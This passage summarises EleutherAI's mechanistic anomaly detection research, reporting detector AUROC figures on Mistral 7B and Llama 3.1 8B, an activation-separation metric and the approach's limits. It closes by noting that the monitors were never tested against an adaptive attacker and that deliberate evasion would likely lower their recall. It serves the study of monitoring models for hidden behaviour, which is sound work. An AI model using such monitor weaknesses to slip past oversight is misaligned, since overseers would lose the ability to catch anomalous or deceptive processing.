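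In EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 87% on Mistral 7B. A method that also used the whole batch of test questions reached 94%. This second method did almost as well on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (93%) as on those where they would disagree (96%), which is good evidence that a detector can pick up a difference in processing that doesn't show in the answer.

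The methods did not transfer well to another model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best detector's average AUROC fell to 79%, and Johnston and colleagues found that results on tasks other than arithmetic were often close to chance. Llama had not learned the quirk properly on some tasks, so there was little to detect. But it had learned the quirk on questions about city populations and on judging sentiment, and the detectors still did poorly on both.

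EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces much of the difference to how far apart the two kinds of processing lie in the model's activations. The researchers measured this separation in each layer as

$$\frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the $\mu$ are the mean activations for the two groups and $\text{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the activations. The separation was smaller in Llama, and it predicted the detectors' performance well. An operator could not use it to decide whether to trust a detector, however, because calculating it requires examples of the behaviour that the detector is supposed to discover.

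EleutherAI also tried methods that estimate how parts of the network affect the answer. These methods are closer to the original idea of examining a model's reasons, but according to *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations. The group later made the work a lower priority, noting that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that the detectors would not reliably catch.

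The quirks in these experiments were faulty rules of thumb with a simple trigger, so the results are only indirect evidence about deception. None of the monitors described here was tested against an attacker who knew how it worked and adapted to it. Deliberate evasion would probably lower their recall.
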